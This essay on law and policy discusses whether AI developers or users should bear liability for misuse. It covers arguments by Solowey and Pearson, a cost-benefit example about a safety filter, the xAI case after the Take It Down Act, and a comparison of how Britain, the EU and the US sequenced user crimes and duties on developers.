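The usual argument for shielding developers from liability is that a company selling a general-purpose model to millions of people cannot foresee every use, and that the person who decides to commit a crime is the one at fault. In The Regulatory Review's *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users’ Securities Violations*, Jack Solowey of the libertarian Cato Institute reaches the same conclusion from the principle that liability belongs with whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. A stockbroker with a compliance department can check one trade for less than a developer would spend on guarding against every possible breach of securities law.

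Solowey also worries that regulators and victims would sue the developer first because it has money, leaving it to pay for people who were more clearly to blame. He quotes the economist Tyler Cowen's prediction that full liability for everything an AI system produces would probably bankrupt its provider. He objects to holding a company liable for securities fraud when it did not intend to deceive anyone, because securities fraud normally requires that intention.

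These arguments are strongest for accidental violations. An honest broker wants to obey the law and will pay for advice, so relying on him to prevent violations is often the cheapest option. A fraudster will spend nothing to prevent his own fraud, so the question is which other party can stop him at the lowest cost. For a hosted model, the developer is a strong candidate. Cowen's prediction concerns full liability. The Senate bill that Solowey was criticising would have spared a developer that took reasonable preventive steps, so developers would not have faced unlimited liability.

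Solowey's point about money can also support the case against shielding developers. The person more clearly to blame often cannot pay, so protecting the developer leaves the loss with the victim. A defender of shields could answer that public compensation funds or insurance would help victims without distorting what companies build. The intent requirement already protects developers in criminal court, so they have less need for a special criminal shield. Small companies have a stronger complaint about civil claims, because defending against a meritless lawsuit can cost more than they earn.

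Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, has proposed a model statute under which states would keep their criminal law, consumer protection law and authority over how people use AI, while the federal government would set the rules for developers (Ball). This need not relieve developers of responsibility, provided that Congress writes the federal rules. If Congress only overrides state rules for developers, state law would deal mainly with users and general wrongdoing, and nothing would replace the specific duties those rules placed on developers.

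### Shielding users instead

Stephen Pearson proposes the reverse in *Whodunit?*, a comment in the *Arizona State Law Journal*. He argues that ordinary users should be immune from negligence claims over what an AI system does, but remain liable if they intentionally or recklessly use it to commit a wrong. One of his examples is an elderly blogger who innocently publishes a defamatory story that an AI tool invented. The blogger does not understand the technology, while the company profits from it. Pearson thinks that protecting careless users would encourage people to use AI and give companies a reason to filter out careless uses.

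His proposal is compatible with most crimes for users, since fraud and creating deepfakes require intent or something close to it. It would make the developer more important whenever the user meant no harm, but it does not guarantee that the developer will pay. The radio host who sued OpenAI lost. If a blogger had repeated ChatGPT's claim to thousands of readers, shielding the blogger from liability for negligence might leave a host like him with nobody to sue. Professionals are also a hard case. Pearson begins with a lawyer who filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up, and clients would reasonably expect a lawyer to have looked them up.

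### Whether developers take less care

A company can respond to a user offence only if the offence changes something the company cares about, such as its expected damages or the risk of a scandal. In the earlier negligence example, a $2 million filter prevented $2.5 million of expected harm a year. A developer that has to pay for all the harm will install the filter.

Suppose a filter costs $2 million and prevents $2.5 million of harm. If a liability shield makes the developer responsible for only a fifth of that harm, the filter saves the company just $500,000, so the company leaves it out and victims lose the protection. Now suppose there is no shield, but a new criminal offence for users deters some of the crimes. If it deters 10% of them, the filter still prevents $2.25 million of harm and is worth its cost. If it deters more than 20%, the filter prevents less than $2 million, and the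 company could reasonably stop paying for it. So a developer taking less care after a new offence is created does not by itself show that the developer has escaped responsibility. One would also have to know whether the offence had reduced the crime.

The evidence from other fields mostly concerns removing liability. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found in 2004 that limiting drivers' liability for accidents increased road deaths in American states. Paul Heaton and Eric Helland later found no such effect, so even this better-studied case is disputed. Neither study concerned a rule that punished one party while leaving another's liability unchanged.

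After the Take It Down Act became law in May 2025, xAI introduced its "spicy" mode, while Google and OpenAI continued to restrict sexual images of real people. All three companies were subject to the same American criminal law, so something else must explain why xAI was less careful, such as its search for customers, its owner's views or the size of its safety team. The Act's criminal offence might still have made every company less careful by the same amount, which this comparison could not detect. But xAI did tighten Grok's limits in January 2026, when regulators were investigating the company itself and Musk was promising consequences for users.

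### Crimes and duties that reinforce each other

Many people who favour duties on developers also favour criminalising misuse by users, because user offences can make developers' duties more effective. In Britain, a new user offence can expand the range of content that platforms must remove. In criminal law generally, it can provide the principal offence that accomplice liability requires. The Texas act ties its restrictions on tools directly to user crimes by banning systems built only to produce what the Penal Code forbids.

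Some civil proposals would add the misuser as a defendant alongside the developer. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3502* would make a business that deploys an AI system liable as a developer if it caused the harm by intentionally misusing the system, contrary to an express warranty. A 2026 draft in the US Senate has a similar rule and, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, makes the developer and the deployer jointly liable where both are responsible. The victim could then recover the full amount from either, which protects her if the misuser is bankrupt. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that Trahan released a draft to help victims sue developers and that the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee proposed a framework for catastrophic risks. The Hawley–Murphy bill would cover both developers and users.

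A user offence reinforces a developer's responsibility only where the developer already has a duty or is close enough to the crime to be an accomplice. US federal law places no general duty on developers to prevent deepfakes, so the crime in the Take It Down Act can enlarge only the platforms' duty to remove them. Under such laws, a user offence takes no responsibility away from the developer but adds little, which may disappoint people who expected it to make models safer.

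### Britain, the European Union and the United States

The table compares the order in which the three introduced user crimes and company duties relevant to AI.

| | Crimes for users and suppliers | Duties on companies | Which came first | Sign that one weakened the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Hacking tools (2006 law); making deepfakes and supplying tools for them (in force 2026) | Online Safety Act (2023); power to extend it to AI services (2026) | Hacking-tool crime, then platform duties, then the deepfake crimes | Some, in the rejection of Kidron's amendment, but new crimes also enlarged platforms' duties |
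| European Union | 2024 directive on publishing deepfakes, for states to implement by June 2027 | AI Act duties on general models (from August 2025); ban on undressing tools (December 2026) | Duties on developers | None apparent |
| United States (federal) | Take It Down Act (May 2025) | Platforms' 48-hour removal duty (May 2026), but no general duty on developers | Crime for users | The White House proposal would limit states, but for other stated reasons |

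The United States, which started by regulating users, has no general federal duty on developers, while the EU, which started with developers, has the strongest one. This could support the argument, but the order partly reflects the powers of each government. The EU has limited authority over criminal law and wide authority over its single market, so it would probably have started with companies anyway. The largest developers are also American, which gives them more influence in Washington. And the EU has retreated on liability for reasons unrelated to user crimes. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a proposed directive that would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by AI, because it saw no prospect of agreement.

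Scandals also distort the comparison. The Grok affair increased support both for Britain's offence of supplying undressing tools and for the EU's ban on them. When lawmakers respond to one scandal by creating both offences and duties, the two appear to support each other, even if lawmakers would have imposed stronger duties without the offences. Nobody can know how Britain would have responded to Grok if it had not created any offences. Three cases are too few to separate these explanations, and most of the laws are less than two years old.

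American states would be a better test, because all fifty are under the same federal law and they adopted deepfake crimes at different times. A researcher could compare how often states passed developer duties before and after creating a user offence, using states that had not yet created one as a control. California would complicate the results, since it made distributing sexual deepfakes a crime in 2024 and regulated large developers in 2025, and its legislature regulates most technologies early. Records of failed bills would help with that problem, because if user crimes replaced developer duties, opponents of the duties should have cited the crimes more often in states that already had them.
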